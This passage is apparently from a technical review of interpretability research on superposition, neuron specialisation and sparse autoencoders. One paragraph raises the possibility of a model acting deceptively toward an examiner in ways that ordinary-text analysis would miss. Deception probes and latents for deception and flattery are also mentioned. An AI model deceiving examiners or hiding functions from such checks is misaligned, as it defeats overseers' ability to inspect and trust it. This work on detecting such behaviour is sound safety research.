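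Merged features could mislead someone looking for a shared direction. If deceptive letters in the training data nearly always had a salesman's tone, a network with too few dimensions might store deception and tone as one feature. That feature's direction would be active on many kinds of deceptive letter, but also on honest sales letters.

By contrast, the networks tended to represent mutually exclusive features in overlapping directions, especially opposite ones. Features for deception in exams, in business letters and in fiction would mostly be mutually exclusive, since a text is rarely more than one of these. If real networks have such specialised features and follow the toy model, the features would take up few dimensions. Their partly opposite directions could also explain why some deception probes score below chance outside the setting they were trained on.

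*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that placing correlated features close together can even help, because when features share a lot of their variance, the interference between them can improve the reconstruction of each. "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so a reading of "Christmas" that picks up some "December" is usually more accurate. This effect was strongest in networks that had very few dimensions or were trained with a penalty on large weights, and in those networks related words formed clusters. Vompa points out that a network that relies on such overlaps may handle unusual combinations poorly, such as Christmas in July.

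### A possible link to scaling laws

Larger language models predict text better, and their loss falls roughly as a power of their size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that superposition explains part of this pattern.

Researchers trained a version of the toy model in which some features were much more frequent than others. They controlled how many features it dropped by changing how strongly training shrank the weights. When the network stored only the most frequent features, its loss came from the ones it dropped, so the benefit of adding dimensions depended on how frequent the next features were. When it stored all the features in overlapping directions, the loss came from interference. The squared dot product of two random directions in $m$ dimensions averages $1/m$, so doubling the number of dimensions should halve the loss. The loss followed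 this pattern for a wide range of frequency distributions, although not for very steep ones.

Liu and colleagues then compared the prediction with four families of open language models. They found that loss fell as width to the power −0.91 (±0.04), close to the predicted −1, but other theories of scaling also predict power laws. They also treated each token as a feature and looked for superposition only in the final matrix, which turns activation vectors into predictions of the next token. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how much interference there is in the earlier layers, where most of the features that interest interpretability researchers would be.

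### From toy models to large networks

The case for superposition in large networks depends on four premises:

- there are more useful features than dimensions
- few features are active at once
- the network represents features as directions and adds them together
- representing extra features reduces the loss by more than the interference increases it

The number of features is easy to establish only at a language model's input and output. There, a model may have more than 50,000 tokens to represent in a few thousand dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. For the layers between, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number with sparse autoencoders. They measured how evenly the autoencoder spread its activity over its latents, and converted this into a number of equally active features. In toy models, the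 estimates correlated at 0.94 with the true degree of superposition. In a 70-million-parameter language model, the estimate for an early feed-forward layer was as high as about 20 times its number of neurons. But the estimates depend on the autoencoder's settings, and with a weak penalty on activity they kept rising as the number of latents increased. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using them for comparisons, so the figure of 20 is weak evidence of how many features the model really has.

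In language, few features are plausibly active at once, since most tokens have nothing to do with any particular person or place. This is hard to test directly because the usual methods for finding features rely on the same assumption. The best evidence comes from cases where the assumption probably fails. Bereska and colleagues compressed small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, tasks that probably require most features on every input. When the models had too few dimensions, they lost accuracy instead of representing more features than dimensions. This fits the theory, though the tasks are far simpler than predicting text.

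Researchers have tested linear encoding more than any other premise of superposition. The theory needs only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, so counterexamples to the strong version limit the theory's scope without refuting it. In one counterexample, some language models represent the days of the week around a circle in two dimensions, and moving the representation around the circle changes the model's answers.

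The trade-off between extra features and interference is the hardest premise to check, because nobody can turn off superposition in a large model and compare the loss. The trade-off also depends on the architecture. Elhage and colleagues expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, where inactive neurons use little computation.

As superposition formed in toy networks, they became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to the input designed to cause errors. But training against such attacks did not consistently reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that it reduced the estimated number of features by up to 60% in image classifiers with ten classes, but as much as doubled it in classifiers with two. Wider networks were more likely to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. These results suggest that a network's spare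 capacity affects how many features it keeps.

If two networks store the same features in different overlapping directions, their activation vectors should be less similar than the features themselves. For random directions, a standard measure of similarity falls to roughly the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, so two networks storing the same 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions would score about 0.1. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, compared pretrained vision and language models and found that sparse autoencoder latents matched better across models than raw activation vectors did. Superposition predicts this result, but the result is evidence for it only to the extent that the latents correspond to features the networks use.

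## Whether individual neurons in real networks are specialised

Researchers proposed superposition largely to explain why many real neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Because of these observations, much of the field stopped studying neurons individually and began training second networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the features. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had made some of the original observations, argued that he and others had misread them. Three groups published related experiments in November.

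### The case against neurons, 2020 to 2023

The two best-known examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined in *Zoom In* (2020). One is a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The other is a circuit, meaning a group of neurons and the connections between them. In this circuit, the output of a neuron that detected cars seemed to spread over a set of neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs.

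If dogs and cars rarely fill the same part of a picture, this arrangement would save neurons with little drawback. A later layer could recognise a car by the unusual combination of dog neurons the car activated. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues later did something similar, storing mutually exclusive features in overlapping directions.

Language models looked even less promising. In 2023 Bricken, Templeton and colleagues scored the median neuron of a one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues judged only about 1.7% of neurons in a larger model interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

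### The cat, the car and the dogs reconsidered

Cammarata now thinks the car circuit is ordinary. If the network had stored "car" across the dog neurons, some later neuron would have to detect that combination, and he says none does. He also says this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second one.

He has a different explanation for the cat-and-car neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he believes it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. One could test this by checking whether the neuron also responds to other objects with that shape.

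*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch. That is a fair criticism of this part, and Cammarata himself calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. Even if he is right about both examples, which are the most famous illustrations of superposition, networks might still use superposition elsewhere.

### Neurons that grow offshoots

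Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one concept during training, extends to a neighbouring one, and then extends again from there. For example, one neuron went from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself".

Under recursive generalization, two concepts share a neuron because a chain of small steps connects them, whereas under superposition their sharing a neuron means very little, because the network could have combined unrelated concepts in many equally good ways. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least legible neurons he could find, he saw them spreading into adjacent concepts.

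A patient observer can connect almost any two concepts in a few steps. Cats and cars, for example, are both common in suburban streets. Tracking neurons during training provides a check, since the intermediate steps should appear in the right order. In a stronger test, people would also look for connections between concepts taken at random from different neurons, without knowing which pairs came from the same neuron. If they found convincing links about as often in the random pairs, the links in real neurons would be poor evidence for recursive generalization.

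### Coarser neurons in smaller vision networks

Researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the hardest part of the network to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to architectural problems that made the later layers overflow, and says weak tools made the result look worse. When he trained a version with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

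He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which provide the most direct evidence on specialisation. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, like the car neuron that is replaced by neurons for specific cars in larger networks. If networks packed unrelated concepts together whenever they ran short of neurons, the smallest versions should have had the most arbitrary mixtures.

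This is evidence against arbitrary packing in these networks, but it is compatible with part of the theory of superposition. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also merged features when they had very little space, if the features tended to occur together. Different cars have wheels, windows and roads in common, so a network with little space might merge them for the same reason.

Older networks may be less readable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the most important neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with its most important principal components, which are the directions along which the activation vectors vary most. The principal components accounted for more of the network's function, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Cammarata's improved architecture might make neurons easier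 to interpret than principal components. But even if every neuron were readable, the principal components could still account for more of the network's function, because that function can be spread over many neurons.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Most large language models use gated neurons, and a gated neuron can have two jobs in a way that a simple one cannot. Its activation is

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)$$

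where $h$ is the incoming activation vector and $g$ and $u$ are two input directions. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor decides the sign of $a$. The neuron then adds $a$ times its output vector $w$ to the residual stream, which means that it can push the stream along $w$ or in the opposite direction. Cammarata calls these two ways of being active the neuron's poles, and counts them separately.

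In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and they do not yet understand about 2 to 4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

These percentages depend on the threshold below which activations are ignored. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It counts as specialised for one ship if the threshold is high, but covers much of early twentieth-century travel if the threshold is low.

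The choice of threshold also matters. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10, and 1% of tokens produce an activation above 2. A threshold at the 99th percentile would include all activations above 2, while a threshold at half the maximum would include only those above 5. Cammarata is wary of using one standard for all neurons, and he doesn't think much depends on the exact score.

Errors in the tool made some neurons appear to have extra functions. The tool looked only at earlier words, so it missed that the *Titanic* neuron, when active in seemingly unrelated places, was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". In the sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations, though the samples were small.

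Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected to the impression such numbers give. *Media Monitor* reports his estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because researchers can know that a neuron responds to the *Titanic* without knowing how the network uses that neuron, together with hundreds of thousands of others, to determine what it writes next.

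### What the weak activations carry

A neuron may have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and a vaguer one otherwise. Tigges and colleagues tested how much the weaker activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, in every layer, they kept the most strongly active neurons in the experts that the token was sent to and set the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% of these activations raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They estimate that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

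This is a demanding test because it removes all the weak activations together, and many individually unimportant contributions could have added up to a large effect.

But a small rise in the average loss can come from a large rise on a few tokens. If the loss on one token in a hundred rose to almost four times the average and the loss on the rest stayed the same, the overall rise would also be about 2.9%. Those few tokens might be the ones that require the most careful reasoning. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, in which both factors in the formula for $a$ are negative. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so most of these activations are weak. Some weak activations therefore seem to matter more for reasoning than one would expect from the average loss.

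The figure of 92.2% also leaves out part of the network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the model has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 7.8%. With the shared expert included, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. If one ranks all the neurons together instead, 12% are enough to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. The activity is still sparse, but less so than the 92.2% figure implies.

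inneratom-ai then ran the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, asking how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed went up in every family:

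| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers suggest that larger language models do more than replace broad neurons with narrow ones. If the only change were that one neuron for cars became many neurons for specific cars, a picture or sentence about one car would still activate only one of them, so the number of neurons needed would stay the same. The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the share needed would have fallen to about 1%. The actual share was about 20 times that. The larger model may represent many more things about each token, or spread each thing over more neurons, but the count alone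 doesn't show which. The comparison is also slightly stricter for larger models, because their loss is lower and a 2.9% rise is therefore a smaller absolute increase.

### How many roles a neuron has

Tigges and colleagues start with what a neuron does, rather than whether the texts that activate it have similar meanings. For each important activation, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, then group activations with similar causes and effects into modes. Activations on two texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both.

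Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect, and the rest had a few. One neuron responded to Colorado and had a rare second mode for "tornado". Whether that makes it polysemantic depends on what counts as related, since the two words share little except their spelling. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

They also include random directions as baselines. A random direction in the space of neurons mixes many neurons and should have no specialised function. If its activations fell into a few distinct modes as readily as a neuron's do, their distinctness would come from the grouping method.

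### Testing the descriptions

AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested whether another model could use it to predict the neuron's behaviour. In the first test, called detection, the second model read a description and a passage and had to decide whether the passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.

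Random text is an easy comparison. The description "places in the American West" would pick out the Colorado neuron's passages almost as well as "Colorado" would, because a random passage is unlikely to be about either. The 95% is therefore good evidence that the descriptions have the right subject, but weaker evidence that the neurons are as narrow as described. Using passages about Utah and Wyoming as the comparison, instead of random text, would be a harder test.

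The simulation test was more demanding. The researchers switched off a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values that the second model had guessed from the description, token by token. These guesses undid 73% of the damage that perfect guesses would have undone. The test covers only strong activations, where the descriptions work best.

A third test reversed the procedure. A model used the description to write new text meant to activate the neuron, and this text activated it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that matched the neuron's subject only by accident would be unlikely to achieve this. The result shows that the description identifies one powerful way to activate the neuron, although there may be others.

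One reply to this work raises a broader worry about the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters recalls that researchers took up this kind of interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Descriptions based on ordinary text are least reliable in those situations. A neuron might have one clear function on ordinary text and another that appears only when the model is deceiving an examiner, and a sample without such cases would make that neuron look monosemantic.

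### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap instead examine what a neuron contributes when it is active. They describe this contribution in words using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each of a function's outputs changes when each of its inputs changes slightly. The J-lens averages these matrices over many positions in many texts to get one linear map for each layer. Applying the map to the vector $w$ that a neuron adds to the residual stream gives a ranked list of the words that the neuron makes the model more likely to output. This list describes the neuron's positive pole, and the list for $-w$ describes its negative pole.

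The neuron that contributes "John" in texts about password cracking and about the Gospels shows why looking at a neuron's output can be more informative than looking at its inputs. Its gate opens only when its other factor is negative, so in practice it always adds $-w$, which promotes "John". This is closer to a shared direction than to a mixture, since the network uses one vector for the same name in two different contexts.

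Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so researchers don't have to reinterpret it at every layer.

The J-lens has limits that could make neurons look cleaner than they are. Gurnee and colleagues designed it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, which they think are a small part of what the model computes. A neuron could add "John" along with grammatical information that never appears as a word, and the list would show only "John". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the lists can also include spurious words and that some positions contribute very noisy values to the average. Their improved version of the lens works mostly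 by discarding the positions that give poor readings.

### Whether one role at a time counts against superposition

In the standard view, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe it in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. Superposition works only if the features that share neurons are rarely active together, so the hypothesis does not require a neuron to do several things at the same moment.

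Suppose a neuron serves five unrelated features, each active on 0.5% of tokens and independent of the others. At least one is active on about 2.5% of tokens, and two or more are active on only about 1% of those. A single strong activation of this neuron would nearly always have one clear cause, even though the neuron is as polysemantic as the theory says. So finding that a neuron has one role in each context is equally consistent with superposition and with no superposition. Distinguishing them requires counting the neuron's unrelated roles across all contexts, which is why the modes in Tigges and colleagues are better evidence than a clean explanation of any one activation.

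Shone and Dunlap's 1% is also better evidence than it first appears, because it concerns outputs. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector. If it served both "John" and "purple" through superposition, that vector would need a component for each, and the neuron would add some "purple" whenever it added "John". Other neurons would have to cancel the "purple". The list of words for the vector should therefore include both concepts, and Shone and Dunlap rarely found such lists. This counts against superposition among neurons, at least when each neuron serves a few strong features that can be translated into words with the lens. The method would miss a neuron that made tiny contributions to hundreds of features, because none of them would stand out.

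Because Cammarata's audit counts poles separately, a neuron whose positive pole detects one thing and whose negative pole detects something unrelated would count as two clean poles. But that neuron would be storing two features in one dimension, in opposite directions, as the smallest toy networks learned to do. It therefore matters how often a neuron's two poles are related, which the 90% figure doesn't measure.

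Recursive generalization predicts that a neuron's roles will be related, but superposition can also produce related roles, because toy networks sometimes give similar directions to features that occur together. A neuron that responded to the *Titanic* and to steam engines might have extended one role to a related one, or it might store two correlated features. Unrelated roles would therefore be much stronger evidence for superposition than related roles are against it.

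*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and that superposition is only one possible explanation of it. The rotated "red" and "circle" features were an example of mixed neurons without superposition. A network could also have neurons that each respond to a single feature and still use superposition in the residual stream.

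Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this last arrangement in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression far more because every layer has to use it. Linsefors also cites a method for dividing a model's parameters into components, which found fewer active components than neurons in the feed-forward layers. The method would probably have found more if those layers held many more features than neurons.

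By inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which all write to a residual stream with a few thousand dimensions. Even if every neuron stood for exactly one concept, their output vectors could not all be at right angles to each other. Finding such neurons would therefore show that the network computes with separate units, but not that it passes information between layers along separate directions in the residual stream, where researchers usually place their probes.

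### From readable neurons to a readable network

Overlap in the residual stream makes it harder to work out what the neurons do together. The direct connection between two neurons in different layers depends on the dot product of the first neuron's output vector with the second neuron's input directions. When directions overlap, many of these dot products differ from zero by accident. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are useless or harmful to the model. They can be strong even between components that are never active together on real text, so someone who read the network's circuits from its weights alone could find a link between "Titanic" and "purple" that never affects anything. Tracing which neurons affect one another on real text, as Tigges and colleagues do, reduces this problem, but the result then depends on the texts used.

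Many concepts may also be represented by groups of neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) looked for sets of neurons that are active together in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, and treated each set as a feature. These features steered the models better than sparse autoencoder latents did. Features with related meanings shared some combinations of neurons, which resembles Hinton and colleagues' example in which the pattern for a chimpanzee has one part common to all apes. In such a network, someone looking for one neuron per concept would find only pieces of the shared and specialised parts.

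Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion about facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability, *Media Monitor* reports. By December 2025, his team had already shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards solving specific safety problems directly, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. By that standard, neurons have to be useful as well as readable. In a second set of experiments, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search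 but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons were about as effective as trained methods.

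## How sparse autoencoders extract features

If a network spreads its features over many neurons, researchers need a way to find the features' directions. Probes alone aren't enough, because someone has to choose a property and collect labelled examples before training one. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions without labels, such that each activation vector is roughly the sum of a few of them. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored their features this way.

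### Training a sparse autoencoder

Researchers choose one place in a trained model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. They run a large amount of text through the model and record the activation vector at that place for every token. Then they train a second network to rebuild these vectors, leaving the original model unchanged. For an activation vector $h$, the second network computes

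$$z = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

This has the same form as a feed-forward layer, with latents in place of neurons. The encoder calculates each latent's value using that latent's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by the latent's value and adds up the results. There are often dozens of times as many latents as entries in $h$.

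Accurate reconstruction is not enough. With two latents per dimension, the autoencoder could copy the positive and negative part of every entry of $h$ and reveal nothing. Most latents therefore have to be zero on any given token. The original way to achieve this was an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the latents' values to the loss:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active. Researchers fix the length of each direction at one because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the values tiny and the directions long.

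The penalty also makes active latents too small. Suppose a single feature with value $v$ is active and one latent has exactly the right direction. Minimising $(v - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = v - \lambda/2$. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the latent's value is 0.9 for a feature with value 1, and 0 for a feature with value 0.1 or less.

The TopK rule avoids this by dropping the penalty. The autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. If $k$ is 2 and the values are 3.1, 0.2, 2.4 and 0.9, it keeps only 3.1 and 2.4. But every token then gets the same number of latents, regardless of how much information it carries. A variant called BatchTopK sets only the average number of latents per token across a batch, and another, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent.

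A latent that never activates gets little training, so it tends to stay inactive, or "dead". Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents died in large TopK autoencoders until researchers added a second loss term, which trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. This reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million latents for GPT-4.

Sparse optimisation could find a better combination of latents for each vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses the simple encoder instead, partly because a stronger method might recover features that the network cannot use.

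### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same two steps as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It takes the vector that enters a feed-forward layer and is trained to produce the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, so it approximates what the layer computes.

Transcoders make it easier to trace how one latent affects another. If latent $i$ has value $z_i$ and direction $D_i$, and an active latent $j$ in a later transcoder has encoder row $u_j$, the direct effect of $i$ on $j$ is $z_i\,(D_i \cdot u_j)$. The dot product is the same for every input. With ordinary autoencoders, the path between two latents goes through the original layer's nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection depends on the input. However, the transcoder's simpler connections describe the original model only as accurately as the transcoder imitates it.

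### The one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues gave the first detailed demonstration on a single-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They recorded the neurons' activations on 8 billion tokens and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, but focused mainly on one with 4,096.

One latent in the dictionary responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic, and the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The dictionary for a second transformer, trained from different starting weights, contained a very similar latent, with a correlation of 0.91.

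To find out whether such latents were typical, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented. In an automated test, a language model used descriptions of the units to predict which tokens they made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% expected by chance.

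The difference is large, but it comes from one rater and a very small model. The model had few neurons for so much text, so it probably had to share them among features more than larger models do, which makes it a favourable case for the autoencoder.

In 2024 Templeton and others at Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on the model's middle layer, of which about 12 million were ever active. Shi and colleagues report that some latents were for deception, flattery and security flaws in code, and that fixing selected latents at chosen values changed the model's output in the expected way.

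### From latents to features

People who use sparse autoencoders often reason that if a few latents at a time can rebuild the activation vectors, and those latents are easy to understand, then the latents are the network's features. This follows only if the features add up to the activation vector, whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild is unimportant, another training run would find the same latents, and the scores researchers use to judge latents are low when there is nothing to find.

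### Reconstruction error

In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much the model's prediction loss increased. This was 21% of the increase caused by deleting the activations, so they describe 79% of the loss as recovered. Their largest dictionary recovered 94.5%.

Such percentages overstate an autoencoder's quality when the baseline is a model that barely works. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the reconstructions and to 13 with the whole activation vector set to zero. The autoencoder has recovered 10 of the 11 points, or 91%, but a rise from 2 to 3 is enormous for a language model. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposes asking how much computation it would take to train a model only as good as the one running on reconstructions. The best result Bushnaq knew of was for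 the GPT-4 autoencoder, where the answer was a tenth of the original training computation. Bushnaq guesses that most were between a hundredth and a tenth. These figures are rough because they extrapolate from scaling curves and few papers give the necessary numbers.

A defender could answer that the missing part consists of rare features, which a larger dictionary would pick up. This seems to be only partly true. Shi and colleagues cite a curve that Engels and others fitted to autoencoders for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model:

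$$\text{unexplained variance} = 0.186 + 2.708\,\hat{d}^{\,-0.317}$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the number of latents. The curve gives about 31% at 16,000 latents and 22% at a million, and never falls below 18.6%. The floor is an extrapolation, but the same work also found that larger dictionaries mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Variance is also a poor guide to importance. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction, although disrupting that direction hardly changed the model's output after the first token. An autoencoder trained partly to preserve the model's output used two latents for the same cluster. Even very crude methods can explain a lot of variance. *StefanHex's Shortform* reports that sorting activation vectors into clusters and replacing each vector with its cluster's average explained 72 to 87% of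 the variance, about as much as basic sparse autoencoders do.

Some people who replied to Bushnaq accept the criticism but argue that an autoencoder can still be useful if its latents help with practical tasks. This is a reasonable defence of the tool, but it means giving up the claim that the dictionary is a complete list of features.

### Different latents from different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK autoencoders on a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had about 32,000 latents and received the same data in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

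They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs to maximise their overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and its decoder direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one.) By this measure, 42% of the latents were shared. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they trained nine dictionaries on the smaller model, each with a different seed, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

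Some of the unshared latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary was completely different. A researcher who had trained only the first autoencoder might have reported it as a highly specialised feature of the network, without knowing that training with another seed produced nothing like it.

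Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, and smaller dictionaries were more stable than larger ones. Shi and colleagues cite two autoencoders with 3,072 latents each, where 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other.

The best defence of sparse autoencoders comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable latents because those are active less often. Unstable latents mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation.

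Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs occupied much the same subspace, even though the individual directions differed. This can happen when a concept needs several dimensions. For example, some models represent the days of the week on a circle. One autoencoder might place its latents at Monday and Thursday and another at Tuesday and Friday, and both pairs would span the same plane. The overlap is limited evidence for a common subspace, because the unstable latents spanned the equivalent of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and two subspaces that large overlap a lot by chance. Still, these results suggest that a latent found with many seeds probably reflects something in the network's activations, while a latent found with one seed may be an arbitrary choice.

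### Good scores on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent. The language model then read passages with some tokens highlighted and judged whether the latent was active on those tokens.

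In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so an easy test alone doesn't explain the overlap. A random transformer still gives a word a fairly consistent activation vector, so an autoencoder can find a latent accurately described as "the word *file*", even though the latent reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned.

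Other measurements do distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts, but in random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Bricken and colleagues saw the same thing in 2023 when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and got many single-word latents and few others that made sense. The gap is clearest where researchers know what the network should represent. Shi and colleagues describe a test on transformers trained on chess moves, in which the best dictionaries reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a random transformer.

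According to a reply in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, who have both worked on sparse autoencoders, were among those who accepted the results of Heap and colleagues but attributed them partly to how the descriptions were produced and scored. If they are right, the evidence that latents are meaningful is also weaker, because much of it came from scores of this kind.

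### Directions that stay close to random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at once and some far more frequent than others. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The test is demanding because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas their autoencoders for a real model used about one active latent for every fourteen dimensions.

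They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B while preventing parts of them from learning. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In another, the directions never moved, and in a third, the encoder's weights didn't. For BatchTopK autoencoders, Korznikov and colleagues found:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing facts |
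|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
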